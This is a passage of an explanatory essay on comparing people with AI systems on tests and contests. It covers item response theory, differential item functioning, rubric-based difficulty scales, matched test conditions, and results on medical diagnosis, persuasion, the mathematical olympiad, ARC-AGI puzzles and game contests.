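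This defence does not apply to comparisons with people. A ten-point drop leaves the order of the models unchanged because it affects all of them. But it may not affect people, who did not learn from the old test set, so it can easily move a model from above the human baseline to below it. Similarly, an error in the answer key lowers every honest solver's score by about the same amount. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Hardt, 2025) lists among the standard criticisms that test scores give a skewed picture of what models can do, "especially when comparing humans and machines". Benchmarks are good evidence that this year's model is better than last year's, but much poorer evidence that it is better than a lawyer.

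Human baselines of this kind may also be getting harder to produce. Marro and colleagues argue that people are losing the ability to write questions that challenge the best models, or to check the answers. They call this the post-comprehension regime. They propose an alternative in which models write the questions and people only referee. This can still rank the models, but it produces no human score.

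## Statistical scales that hold both people and AI systems

If people can no longer sit every new test, researchers might still compare a model that took one test with people who took another. Raw percentages don't allow this because they depend on the difficulty of the questions as well as the ability of the test-taker. Exam boards have had the same problem for decades, since pupils in different years sit different exams. One of their main tools is item response theory, a family of statistical models that estimate test-takers' ability and questions' difficulty together. *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a systematic review, concludes that the theory could put people and language models on a single scale even if they answered different questions, though this potential is "largely untapped".

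### How item response theory separates ability from difficulty

The two-parameter logistic model, a widely used version of the theory, gives the probability P of a correct answer as

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the test-taker's ability, b is the question's difficulty, a is its discrimination, and e is the constant equal to about 2.718. Ability and difficulty share one scale, so a test-taker whose ability equals the question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly. Discrimination is how steeply that chance rises around that point as ability increases. It is separate from difficulty. *LLMs Struggle to Measure What Distinguishes Students of Different Proficiency Levels* (2026) notes that a hard question does not necessarily distinguish strong test-takers from weak ones.

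Suppose a person has an ability of 1, a model has an ability of 1.5, and every question has a discrimination of 1. On a test with questions of difficulty 0, the person would get 1 / (1 + e^(−1)), or 73%, and the model would get 82%. On a test with questions of difficulty 2, the person would get 27% and the model 38%. If the person took only the easier test and the model only the harder one, the person would score much higher, 73% to 38%, despite having the lower ability.

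Statisticians estimate these numbers by finding the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the right and wrong answers. The two tests must be linked, for example by a few shared questions. Each question must also have the same relative difficulty for both groups, so that a person and a model of equal ability have the same chance of getting it right. If a question is harder for people than for models of equal ability, no single value of b describes it.

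The word "relative" matters because the formula uses only the difference θ − b. If every question were one unit harder for models than for people, the answers would look the same as if the models had one unit less ability. Researchers cannot use the answers to distinguish these two cases, only to detect whether some questions are unusually hard for one group compared with the rest of the test.

### Whether the same questions are hard for both

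A question shows differential item functioning when test-takers of equal ability from two groups have different chances of answering it correctly. Exam boards look for this to catch unfair questions, such as a mathematics problem whose wording confuses pupils still learning the language.

In 2026, Zeinfeld, Strugatski and colleagues, in *Identifying Items on Which Humans and Chatbots Diverge Using Differential Item Functioning*, applied the method to people and chatbots. They had answers from 931 school students to a 22-question chemistry test, and from more than 4,800 people to 40 quantitative questions in a university entrance exam. Six chatbots took each test 20 times. For each question, Zeinfeld and colleagues fitted the equation

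log-odds of a correct answer = β0 + β1R + β2G + β3(R × G)

where R is the test-taker's score on all the other questions, which stands in for ability, and G is 0 for a person and 1 for a chatbot. If β2 and β3 are both zero, then knowing that the test-taker is a chatbot adds nothing once its ability is known. A non-zero β2 means that one group has an advantage, and a non-zero β3 means that the advantage changes with ability.

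They flagged 10 of the 22 chemistry questions and 10 of the 40 entrance-exam questions, some of which favoured the chatbots and some people. Average scores on the whole chemistry test were close, at 71% for students and 76% for chatbots, but scores on some individual questions differed widely. On a question about a series of changes to a solution, 92% of the chatbots' answers were right, compared with 43% of the students'. On one that relied on a diagram with the solvent molecules left out, 48% of the chatbots' answers were right, compared with 92% of the students'.

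To check for false alarms, Zeinfeld and colleagues repeated the analysis 50 times with randomly chosen people in place of the chatbots. The entrance exam produced none. Three chemistry questions were flagged in more than a tenth of the runs, including one of the ten flagged in the original analysis. A bigger weakness is that the 120 chatbot responses to each test came from only six models. Twenty runs of one chatbot mostly repeat the same response patterns, so the sample is closer to six test-takers than to 120.

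A flagged question can still be a good one. Maeda and Lu (2025), in *Finding Words Associated with DIF*, studied 42,180 questions written for US state school assessments and found that many of the words associated with differential functioning belonged to minor topics that the tests covered on purpose. Reading diagrams is likewise part of chemistry. The flagged chemistry questions may show that "chemistry ability" is several abilities, which tend to go together more in students than in chatbots.

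Other differences are accidental. In *Performance and failure modes of AI chatbots on a novel concept inventory* (2026), a flaw in the English translation of a physics question caused GPT-5.2 to choose the wrong answer in 97% of runs, while 87% of first-year students answered the question correctly.

Researchers can also estimate each question's difficulty separately from people's answers and from models' answers, then correlate the two sets of estimates. Simulations in *Psychometric Alignment* (2024) show that this correlation stays high when one group is merely more able, and falls as more questions function differently for the two groups. Results with real models are mixed. *Predicting Human Psychometric Properties Using Computational Language Models* (2022) reported correlations of 0.79 for questions that need world knowledge and 0.62 for questions about how word meanings relate. But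 *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) found little or no positive correlation on most of its datasets, and on MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, the correlation was mostly absent or negative. *Do LLMs Give Psychometrically Plausible Responses in Educational Assessments?* (2025) found a correlation of 0.56 at best, on a set of reading questions. On some scales of the US national school assessment, certain models were more confident of the right answer when the question was harder for people.

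The assumption holds for some kinds of question and fails for others, and it may become less true as models improve. A model that gets nearly everything right fails mainly on odd questions, such as those with an ambiguous phrase or a wrong answer key, and there is no reason to expect these to be the questions people find hard.

One remedy is to build the common scale only from questions that work similarly in both groups. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) does this for models tested in different languages. It uses the quarter of questions whose difficulty rank changes least between languages as anchors to align the scales, then tests the other questions against them. The same method could work for people and models if enough questions can serve as anchors and those anchors still cover the ability being measured.

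### ADeLe: difficulty from a rubric

*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi et al., 2025) rates the difficulty of questions using written rubrics instead of test-takers' answers. Its system, ADeLe ("annotated demand levels"), has 18 scales for what a question demands. Eleven cover cognitive abilities such as logical reasoning, verbal comprehension and understanding other minds, and five cover fields of knowledge. The last two are atypicality, which is how unlikely the question is to have appeared elsewhere, and volume, which reflects how long a competent person would take.

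Each scale runs from 0, for no demand, to 5 and above, with a description and three example questions for every level. One question from a well-known psychological test is where Sally will look for her marble after Anne has secretly moved it. Zhou and colleagues suggest that this question might rate 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning.

Rating questions by hand would be slow, so GPT-4o applied the rubrics to 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. On a sample, its ratings correlated with a consensus of five people at 0.75 to 0.94, depending on the scale. This shows that GPT-4o and the five people applied the rubrics similarly, though both sets of ratings could be wrong about which questions are hard.

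To measure a model's ability on one scale, Zhou and colleagues keep only the questions on which no other demand is rated higher than the one being measured. They calculate the share of questions the model answers correctly at each level and fit a falling logistic curve. The model's ability is the level at which the curve crosses 50%. For knowledge of natural science, the filter left 3,785 questions, and Meta's Llama-3.1-405B had an ability of 4.3. It should succeed about half the time on questions at level 4.3, more often below that level and less often above it.

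Llama's accuracy on those questions was 62%. If each of the 699 level 5 questions appeared 500 times, its accuracy would fall below 40%, but its success rate at each level would be the same and its ability would still be 4.3. The ability estimate also does not depend on other models' answers. Estimates from item response theory, by contrast, can shift whenever new models join the sample, which is a serious problem because the sample changes every few months.

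Repeating this for all 18 scales gives an ability profile. In Zhou and colleagues' example, a system with abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales faces a question with demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0. They predict that it will fail because its ability on the second scale is below the demand. Across 15 models, a statistical predictor built on the demand ratings forecast success on unfamiliar benchmarks better than the alternatives they tried. This is good evidence that the ratings capture something about what is hard for models, but it doesn't show how people would do at the same levels, so an ability of 4.3 can't yet be compared with human ability.

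### Tying the levels to the world's population

Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, try to fill this gap. They cite a review by Kevin Wei and colleagues that found common faults in human baselines: small samples of whoever was available, people and models answering different questions, and no report of uncertainty. Their alternative is a single reference group, everyone in the world, adults and children alike. A question's level then depends on the proportion p of them who would answer it correctly:

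L = −log_B(p)

B is the base, and the proportion of people who would succeed is divided by B with each step up in level. If B is 10 and 2% of the world would succeed, then L = −log₁₀(0.02), which is about 1.7. Romero and colleagues also use L = log_B(√B / p), which gives about 2.2 for the same question, so anyone who quotes a level should say which formula produced it.

Nobody has tested a random sample of humanity, so p has to come from somewhere else. Romero and colleagues start with five sources of human results:

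- PISA, an international assessment of 15-year-olds
- TIMSS, which tests mathematics and science in the fourth and eighth years of school
- ICAR, a set of reasoning puzzles, taken largely by students and mostly in the United States
- a two-minute reasoning test from UK Biobank, a health study of people who joined between the ages of 40 and 69
- ReliabilityBench, 401 questions answered by 189 residents of the US and the UK

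They then ask a language model to convert each result into an estimate for the world's population. For example, they might give the model a PISA question about walking speed, tell it that 19% of the pupils answered correctly, and ask what percentage of people worldwide would, allowing for age, schooling, forgetting and cognitive decline.

Romero and colleagues tested this step by giving five language models the success rate of a subgroup, such as women or one country's pupils, and asking them to estimate the known rate in the full sample. The table compares the models' errors with the errors from using the subgroup's rate as the estimate.

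| Test | Average error of the models' estimates | Average error with no adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| ICAR | 3–4 percentage points | 6.8 points |
| PISA | 9–11 points | not reported |
| TIMSS | 12–16 points | 12.9 points |

On ICAR the models clearly helped. On TIMSS only two of the five beat the unadjusted rate, both by less than a point, and all five were worse than the unadjusted rates at ordering the questions by difficulty. For one cluster of countries, which included the United States, England and Australia, the estimates correlated at about 0.59 with the true rates. For another, which included Singapore, Finland, Egypt and Indonesia, the correlation was 0.02. Romero and colleagues take this pattern as a sign that the method degrades predictably with cultural distance. But most of the world's people live in countries culturally distant from the English-speaking ones, so the method fails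 where the most extrapolation is needed.

Estimating results for all of humanity is also harder than this check. The subgroups were part of the samples that the models had to estimate, whereas going from 15-year-old pupils to all of humanity means adding babies, pensioners and people who never went to school. No true figure exists for comparison, and the models' estimates differed widely. On 57 TIMSS questions, DeepSeek's estimates for the world differed from the test-takers' actual results by 9 points on average, while the other four models' estimates differed by 43 to 45. DeepSeek's estimates were therefore at least 34 points away from each other model's on average.

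Other research gives little reason to trust such estimates. *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* (2026) distinguishes ranking questions correctly by difficulty from estimating their absolute difficulty correctly, and reports that ten models consistently underestimated difficulty on a Brazilian exam with 1,031 questions. In *Can LLMs Really Understand Item Difficulty Levels?* (2026), GPT-5.4 also tended to underestimate difficulty. If an estimator overestimates how many people would succeed, L is too low, and a model that can answer the question looks less exceptional compared with people than it is.

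Romero and colleagues used these estimates to recalculate the base for each group of scales. The base was about 5.1 for knowledge, 1.6 for comprehension and 17 for attention, so the original assumption of 10 for every group was wrong. Going from level 1 to level 4 divides the share of people who succeed by about 130 in knowledge, but only by about 4 in comprehension.

They report that once the scales are comparable, current AI ranks higher relative to people in knowledge than in other abilities. This is plausible, since a model trained on much of the internet has processed far more text than anyone has read. They list this finding among their contributions but don't publish the models' levels, and the new bases alone don't establish it. By the same arithmetic, a model at level 4 in attention would be even more exceptional.

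The scale also has the least human data at its highest levels, because few people can answer those questions. With a base of 10, one person in 100,000 can answer a question at level 5, or about 80,000 people worldwide. A random sample of 450,000 people, about as many as took PISA, would contain four or five of them. Such data can help show that a system exceeds most people, but there are almost none at the levels involved in claims that a system exceeds the best experts.

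### Whether AI should take human tests at all

Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that the whole approach is mistaken because a psychological test has meaning only for the population on which its makers calibrated it. A heart-rate monitor strapped to a robot arm may show a number, they write, but the robot has no pulse. Likewise, a model can get a score on a human test, but they call it an "ontological error" to read that score as an amount of the human trait.

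The property they want researchers to check is measurement invariance:

F(X | ξ = y, g) = F(X | ξ = y)

X stands for the answers, ξ for the trait, y for a particular amount of the trait, g for the group and F for the distribution of answers. The equation holds when test-takers with the same amount of the trait have the same distribution of answers, whichever group they belong to. A single question that violates this condition shows differential item functioning.

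The best evidence against placing people and models on the same scale comes from personality tests. *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* (2023) found that the links between individual answers and the underlying traits differed substantially between models and people. A model can also get a human-looking score by accident. Suppose it answers 4 out of 5 to every statement, and half the statements are reverse-scored, so that a 4 counts as a 2. Its average is 3, close to the human average, even though its answers don't depend on what the statements say.

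This is much less of a problem for tests of ability. A model that always picks the same option on a four-option exam gets about 25%, so a score of 90% needs another explanation, such as ability or leaked answers. The comparison with a pulse is also weaker here, because solving an equation, unlike having a pulse, is something a robot can do.

Sühr and colleagues allow that comparing people and models on human tests can offer valuable insights, even though their title calls for an end to evaluating AI with such tests. They reject inferring a model's traits from its score. Measurement invariance is not needed to say that a model answered more bar exam questions correctly than most candidates, but it is needed to say that the model has the legal ability of a candidate with that score, or to predict its legal work from how such candidates go on to perform.

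Romero and colleagues also defend the human yardstick by comparing it to the average human foot, which could serve as a unit of length for measuring other objects. They add that human and AI errors do correlate when researchers find a good measure of difficulty, as in simple tasks such as addition and anagrams, or when tasks take people longer. But the foot works as a unit because a foot and a table have length in the same sense. It is disputed whether people and models have abilities in the same sense, and the mixed results on question difficulty suggest that the answer differs across abilities.

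Researchers also differ on what counts as one test-taker. Sühr and colleagues point out that some treat a model as an individual and others as a whole population, often without saying why. One leaderboard lists about 4,500 models, but many derive from a few originals, so they are not comparable to 4,500 independent people. Until researchers agree on what to count, the size of a sample of AI test-takers is unclear, and any statistical test of invariance is hard to interpret.

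In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet argued that developers can game human intelligence tests by solving the puzzles themselves and writing the solutions into the program. He still thought psychometrics could guide the design of new tests for AI, which should measure how well a system acquires new skills. Sühr and colleagues also want tests designed for AI. Such tests might describe AI systems better, but the capability premise is a comparison with people, so people would have to take the tests too, and researchers would have to check that the questions work the same way for people as for AI systems.

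## Experiments and contests under matched conditions

When people and AI systems answer the same questions, one side may get practice, a search engine or ten attempts while the other gets none of these. If their scores then differ, nobody can tell how much of the gap comes from ability. Researchers can reduce this doubt by matching the conditions in experiments and contests, and doing so sometimes changes the result.

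### Performance, competence and species-fair tests

In *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (2020), the psychologist Chaz Firestone argued that researchers should take the same care with machines that psychologists take with children and animals. Tests show performance, but the claims researchers draw from them are usually about competence. In *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation* (2024), Millière and Rathkopf contrast a student who does well only by cheating with a competent student who panics and fails. In *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues describe a child who fails a test about other people's beliefs because she does not understand the wording of the question.

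Firestone wanted comparisons to be "species-fair", an idea from research on animals. In the mirror test for self-recognition, researchers put a mark on an animal's body and see whether it uses its reflection to remove the mark. An animal that recognises itself may fail because it does not mind the mark.

Firestone proposed three ways to make a comparison fairer. Researchers can give the machine human limits, give people the machine's limits, or give each side a different version of the task that tests the same ability. He and Zhenglong Zhou used the second method in their experiments. Image-recognition programs sometimes confidently name an object in a picture that looks to people like television static. The program has to choose a name from a fixed list, while a person can say "static", so their different answers may not mean that they see the picture in completely different ways. People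 did much better than chance when Zhou and Firestone asked them to guess which name a machine had chosen.

A 2022 study of grammar shows how much mismatched conditions can matter. Yair Lakretz and colleagues tested people and language models on sentences with one clause nested inside another. In "The dog that the boys near the car chase barks", the reader has to match "barks" to "dog" across a clause that has its own subject and verb. People did better than the models on the hard sentences. But Millière and Rathkopf note that the people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models were given only the sentences.

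The AI researcher Andrew Lampinen repeated the test with a few examples in the models' prompt. The models then did as well as people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than the people had faced. Lampinen also reanalysed the human data and found that people may have done no better than chance on the hardest sentences at first. If so, the original study compared practised people with unpractised models. The examples could have taught the models some grammar as well as explaining the task, but so could the training that people received.

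### Failures that hide ability

Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, measured how much such side demands lower a model's score. They tested 13 open models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) on four kinds of task, each in a more demanding and a less demanding format.

For number-pattern analogies and trick word problems, Hu and Frank either asked the model to write the answer or only checked whether it gave the right answer a higher probability than the listed alternatives. For predicting the last word of a passage and recognising grammatical sentences, they either asked the model an explicit question about the language or measured the probabilities it gave to the words themselves.

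Models generally scored lower in the more demanding format, and the gap was wider for smaller models. The effect of size was statistically significant for analogies (p = 0.009), grammar (p = 0.046) and word prediction (p = 0.005), but not for the trick problems. Hu and Frank also tested one model on analogies and word prediction at ten points in its training, and its ability showed earlier in the less demanding format.

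Guessing can explain part of this evidence. A model with no relevant ability will pick the right answer from two options about half the time, but it will almost never write the right answer by chance. Weak models should therefore score much higher at choosing than at writing, even if they have no hidden ability. The grammar and word-prediction results avoid this problem because guessing yields 50% in both formats of the grammar task, and in the word-prediction task the researchers compared probabilities rather than counting correct answers.

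If the trend continues, question wording should matter less for the much larger models of 2026, but these models still face other side demands, such as keeping track of a long series of their own actions.

Millière and Rathkopf call it "auxiliary oversight" to assume that every failure shows a lack of ability. This is one of their two types of anthropocentric bias, which roughly means judging models by human standards without justifying those standards. They give three causes of misleading failures:

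- **Side demands of the task**, such as a question format that the model handles badly.
- **Too little computation while answering.** One experimental model had to fill the gap in a sentence about someone who needed larger jars because "the ___ were too big". With a few internal steps it preferred "jars", and with more steps it preferred the correct answer, "glow sticks".
- **Interference from another process.** Small networks trained on a form of addition can develop a general method and still make mistakes because answers they memorised earlier get in the way.

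Researchers often disagree about what counts as a side demand. In 2023, Taylor Webb and colleagues reported that language models matched or beat the average person on letter puzzles such as "ABC becomes ABE, so what does MNO become?" Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell then shuffled the alphabet, and the models did much worse. Lewis and Mitchell concluded that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that the models failed because a shuffled alphabet forces the solver to count positions, which language models do badly.

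Both sides have a point, because people solving the shuffled puzzles also have to keep count but can look back at the alphabet in front of them. Webb and colleagues supported their reply by testing a model that could write and run code, and it coped with the shuffled puzzles. Researchers who blame a failure on a particular demand of the task should say which one, remove it and see whether the score rises. Otherwise, they could explain away any failure by naming some demand that the model found hard.

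### Successes that do not show ability

The opposite error is to infer ability from a success that came from luck or memory. A program that outputs random words will occasionally produce a correct proof, and leaked answers can raise a benchmark score.

Many AI researchers work with a definition of capability that guards against false failures but lets in false successes:

M can do φ if there is some set of conditions B under which M reliably does φ.

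Here M is a model and φ is a task. The conditions include the prompt, the settings and the tools. By this definition, failing with one prompt proves little, because another prompt might work. But if the prompt contains the answer, the model will succeed reliably and show only that it can copy.

Under an alternative definition from philosophy, a model has a capability if it would reliably succeed at the task when it tried. This excludes copied answers, because a model that copies is not solving the problem. It includes models that could do the task but refuse because their developers trained them to. However, it is hard to say what "trying" means for a model. In practice, researchers change the details of a problem that should not matter and keep those that should. For example, a model that has only memorized a sum will get the answer wrong when the numbers change.

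It is also a mistake to treat any difference from the human method as proof that a model lacks real competence. Millière and Rathkopf call this "mechanistic chauvinism", their second type of bias. They argue that a network with a general method for addition is competent at addition even if no person adds that way, whereas a giant table of memorised sums is not, because it fails on any sum outside the table.

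Ying, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*, make a related distinction between human-level AI, which gets as many answers right as people do, and human-like AI, which also shows similar errors and uncertainty. The arguments about existential risk and abundance depend only on human-level AI, since a drug, for example, works equally well whether or not the AI that designed it thought like a chemist.

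### The conditions to match

A comparison can go wrong through any of the following conditions, and most contests leave at least one unmatched.

| Condition | A common mismatch | How to match it |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | People see an explanation and the model sees only the question | Put the explanation in the prompt |
| Practice | Only one side gets examples or feedback | Give both the same examples, and report first answers separately |
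| Tools | One side has reference works or code and the other has nothing | Allow both sides the tools they would use at work |
| Time | People have minutes, while the model has as much computation as its developer will buy | Report scores at several limits for both |
| Attempts | A system generates thousands of answers and submits one | Count all the answers generated, and allow people equal submissions |
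| Pay | People earn a flat fee and gain nothing from care | Reward correct answers |
| Cost | Only the score appears | Report what each answer costs on both sides |

The scoring also has to be fair. Ying and colleagues gave 117 people a sample of questions from nine benchmarks on topics such as irony, moral judgement and social reasoning. People agreed with the benchmarks' "correct" answers 69.7% of the time on average, but only 45% of the time on recognising supportive language, which is worse than guessing. A model that scored 90% there would match the benchmark's labels more often than people do, but it would be odd to call that superhuman social understanding. The exact figures deserve some caution because people answered with sliders instead of the original multiple-choice format, which is itself a change in conditions.

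No experiment can match every condition for people and models, and which conditions matter most depends on the claim being tested. Speed is relevant to whether a company could replace a worker with a model, but not to whether the model reasons better than a person.

### Doctors without their usual aids

*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), by Harsha Nori and colleagues at Microsoft, reported a large AI advantage. The researchers turned 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into exercises. Each participant began with a short description of the patient, asked questions, ordered tests that each had a price, and then gave a diagnosis.

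Twenty-one doctors from the US and the UK averaged 20% correct on a set of 56 cases. Microsoft's system, which made OpenAI's o3 model act as a panel of doctors, got 80%. The tests it ordered also cost less, about $2,400 per case compared with nearly $3,000 for the doctors.

But the doctors could not use search engines, AI or any other online medical source, because the cases and their answers were already in print and a search might have found them. A doctor with a baffling patient would normally look things up, ask a colleague or refer the patient to a specialist. The doctors in the study were all generalists, while the cases came from many specialties and were hard enough for a leading journal to print. The model had been trained on a vast medical literature, so in effect it had reference material that the doctors were denied.

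The study shows that the system beats unaided generalists at unusual cases in written form. The gap is so large that reference books alone might not close it, but Microsoft could have tested this by giving the generalists a search tool that blocked the published cases. The study also tested o3 without the software around it. The model alone got about 79% correct at a cost of around $7,850 per case, so the panel arrangement saved a lot of money but added very little accuracy.

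### AI against expert persuaders

A persuasion contest has no answer key, so researchers have to measure what the audience does. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) compared AI with debate champions and professional canvassers. AI was more persuasive than the champions and nearly three times as effective as the canvassers at getting people to donate real money.

This is stronger evidence than a survey of people who say an argument moved them, because a donation costs something. The AI is also compared with experts, a much harder standard than members of the public. But a ratio doesn't give the absolute size of an effect. If a canvasser raised the share of people who donate by two percentage points, an AI three times as effective would raise it by six, and most people would still do what they would have done anyway.

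The result is evidence against the view that skilled persuaders were already close to the limit of persuasion. It bears less directly on Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction, which was about persuading people to act against their own interests. Giving to charity is usually not against the donor's interests in the relevant sense, and someone who gives a few dollars might refuse to hand over a password or a vote. The medium also matters, because a typed conversation deprives canvassers of the voice and facial expressions they normally rely on, while an AI can produce a page of relevant facts in seconds.

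### The mathematical olympiad and its graders

Mathematics contests come closer to matched conditions, because their rules already fix the problems, the time and the marking. In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind both announced gold-medal scores on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils. Each company's experimental model solved five of the six problems within the contest's time limits and scored 35 out of 42. The problems were new, so the models could not have memorised the answers.

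The olympiad's own coordinators marked Google DeepMind's solutions, while OpenAI recruited three former medallists to mark its model's. This leaves more room for doubt about OpenAI's result, although OpenAI published the proofs for anyone to check. Neither company disclosed how much computation it used or how many candidate solutions its system explored for each one submitted, whereas each pupil worked alone for nine hours over two days. Several pupils still got full marks, beating both models.

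Results with Gemini 2.5 Pro, then publicly available, show how much depends on the set-up. MathArena, a project that tests models on new contest problems, had human judges mark the model's solutions, which earned about 31% of the points, too few for a bronze medal. Yichen Huang and Lin Yang then put the same model inside a program that made it repeatedly check and revise its proofs, and reported correct solutions to five problems. They judged the proofs themselves, and at first they gave the model a hint about the general method for two of the problems. Even allowing for that, a fair assessment of the model's ability at olympiad mathematics has to specify the set-up.

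### What people score on ARC puzzles

François Chollet objects to measuring intelligence by skill at a task, because a developer can raise a system's skill with enough training data. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, he defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills, given its prior knowledge, its experience and the difficulty of the tasks. By this definition, two chess players with the same rating are not equally intelligent if one reached it after a thousand games and the other after a hundred million.

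François Chollet designed the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1, to limit the advantage of experience. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after some change. The solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The puzzles draw on knowledge that young children have, such as counting and the idea that objects persist.

LeGris, Vong and colleagues (2024), in *H-ARC*, recruited 1,729 people online to measure human performance on all 800 public ARC puzzles. An earlier estimate of human accuracy, 83.8%, came from only 40 of the easier ones. Most participants received five puzzles chosen at random. Participants completed a tutorial and a short quiz, then had three attempts at each puzzle and learned after each attempt whether they were right.

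| Public puzzles | One attempt | Two attempts | Three attempts | Puzzles that at least one person solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training set (400) | 59.9% | 72.6% | 76.2% | 98.8% |
| Evaluation set (400) | 47.8% | 60.2% | 64.2% | 98.8% |

"Human performance" on the evaluation set can therefore mean anything from 48% to 99%. The last column pools the results of about ten people per puzzle with three attempts each, so it has the same problem as the pooled score on FrontierMath.

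The averages are uncertain too. On the evaluation set, 242 of 946 people gave up before finishing. The average would have been 55.9% if they had failed all their remaining puzzles and 68.9% if they had solved them all. One in six people solved none of their puzzles. People received $10, plus $1 if they solved one randomly chosen puzzle and explained it adequately. With so little reward for effort, the averages may understate what people could do if it mattered to them.

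Attempts were also hard to match between people and AI. A system based on OpenAI's GPT-4o solved 38.5% of the evaluation puzzles with one submission and 42.0% with two. It chose those submissions by a vote among about 8,000 candidate programs per puzzle. A second attempt helped people more than it helped the system, by 12.4 percentage points compared with 3.5, partly because people knew that their first answer was wrong.

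These figures for AI are long out of date. ARC Prize, a foundation that runs the tests, reported in July 2026 that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had scored 97.5% on ARC-AGI-1. ARC Prize verifies scores on unpublished puzzles, so the comparison with the human scores from LeGris and colleagues is inexact, but the model clearly scored far above the average person they tested.

For the harder ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, ARC Prize tested more than 400 members of the public in person and kept only puzzles that at least two people had solved within two attempts. The average person scored 60%. The claim that people "solve 100%" of ARC-AGI-2 means that the group as a whole solved every puzzle, which follows from how ARC Prize chose them. A model that scored 70% would beat the average person but still fail puzzles that some people solved.

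### ARC-AGI-3 and the limits of the system

The third version, released in March 2026, comes closest to Chollet's idea of measuring learning. It puts the player into small video games without any instructions, so the player has to discover the goal and the controls by acting. The score depends on how many actions the player needs as well as on whether it finishes. Under the rule that ARC Prize published at launch, the score for a completed level is

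s = (h / a)², up to a maximum of 1

where a is the number of actions the AI took and h is the number that an efficient first-time human player took. An AI that needs twice as many actions as the person scores 25%, and one that needs ten times as many scores 1%.

If all levels counted equally, a score of roughly 63% on this test could come from a system that finished every level with about 26% more actions than the person, or from one that matched the person on 63% of the levels and failed the rest. The human figure comes from one of the more efficient players, so most people would also score below 100%. The scoring rule leaves out what a model learned in training and how much computation it uses for each action, so it measures how efficiently a system learns during the game, which is only part of Chollet's definition.

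In September 2026, ARC Prize published two scores on the same day for the same model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra: 62.7% and 99.9%. According to *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the lower score came from ARC Prize's Standard harness, which treats models from different companies alike. The higher score came from its Provider Adapter harness, which uses features that OpenAI designed to manage the model's context, the text it can take into account at one time. A long game produces a long record of moves and screens, and a harness that keeps the useful parts available lets the model build on what it learned earlier.

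Van Duijn and colleagues define an agentic language model, one that can act as well as write, by the sum

Agentic LLM = LLM + Harness

By this definition, Astra under the Standard harness and Astra under the Provider Adapter are two different systems, each with one correct score. Van Duijn and colleagues also compare such external memory to a person's notebook. Philosophers who hold that the mind extends into the world say a notebook can be part of a person's thinking if the person consults it reliably. By the same reasoning, a memory system the model always uses is part of the AI.

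Which of the two scores to use depends on the claim. The 62.7% score is better for comparing Astra with another company's model, and ARC Prize treats it as the like-for-like figure. The 99.9% score is better for finding out whether any AI system can learn these games as efficiently as people, provided that nobody tailored the features to the test. People play with their own memory intact, so a harness that limits the model's memory puts the model at a disadvantage. But a model that scores 99.9% in one harness may not perform as well in another, such as the one a customer uses.

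### Advantages in games

Disputes about what counts as part of the system are older than language models. Canaan, Salge and colleagues (2019), in *Leveling the Playing Field*, reviewed famous game contests and listed seven ways in which conditions can differ between people and programs. The two sides may differ in their information about the state of the game, means of acting, amount of practice, stored knowledge and computing power. People also get tired or afraid, and they have common sense that a program lacks.

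IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov 3½ to 2½ in 1997. IBM's team had prepared the machine's openings for him, and Kasparov complained that he had not been able to study its earlier games. In the real-time strategy game StarCraft II, DeepMind's AlphaStar beat two professionals while it could see all visible parts of the map at once. DeepMind then made it move a camera around the map, as people do, and it lost its next match to one of the same professionals. This result is consistent with the wider view having helped, but a single match is weak evidence.

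OpenAI Five, which played the team game Dota 2, received the health and strength of every unit in sight as numbers, while a person would have to click on the units one at a time. Its reaction time of 200 milliseconds was in theory comparable to a person's, but observers saw it interrupt opponents' moves in ways that seemed impossible for people.

Canaan and colleagues conclude that a completely fair contest would require a machine that is essentially a flesh-and-blood human. They also point out that attempts to equalise the aids on both sides can become absurd. If people may use any external tool, a person could let the AI choose every move, and the AI would then be playing itself.

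This is a good argument against a perfect match of conditions but a weak one against contests. An experiment needs to match only the conditions that could explain the result and that the claim excludes. AlphaStar's wide view makes a comparison of strategy unfair, but it is a real advantage if the question is who would win, and it would be useful in managing an electricity grid with similar methods. Advantages such as speed and perfect attention should count as part of the AI's capability in an argument about AI taking control by force, but a claim about planning has to exclude them.

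### Average and worst-case superiority

OpenAI let the public play against OpenAI Five for four days in 2019, and the AI won 99.4% of its competitive games. Canaan and colleagues report that one human team nevertheless beat it ten times in a row. If humans had an independent 0.6% chance of winning each game, the probability of a particular run of ten wins would be about 6 in 10²³, so luck cannot explain the streak. That team was either much stronger than the others or had found a way of playing that the AI could not handle.

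Like superiority across tasks, superiority in a contest can hold on average or in every case. Let w(s) be the AI's chance of winning against an opponent who plays strategy s. The AI is superior on average if the mean of w(s), over the strategies that people normally use, is above one half. It is superior in the worst case if w(s) is above one half for every strategy an opponent could use. Ordinary contests measure average superiority, while testing worst-case superiority requires opponents who deliberately look for weaknesses.

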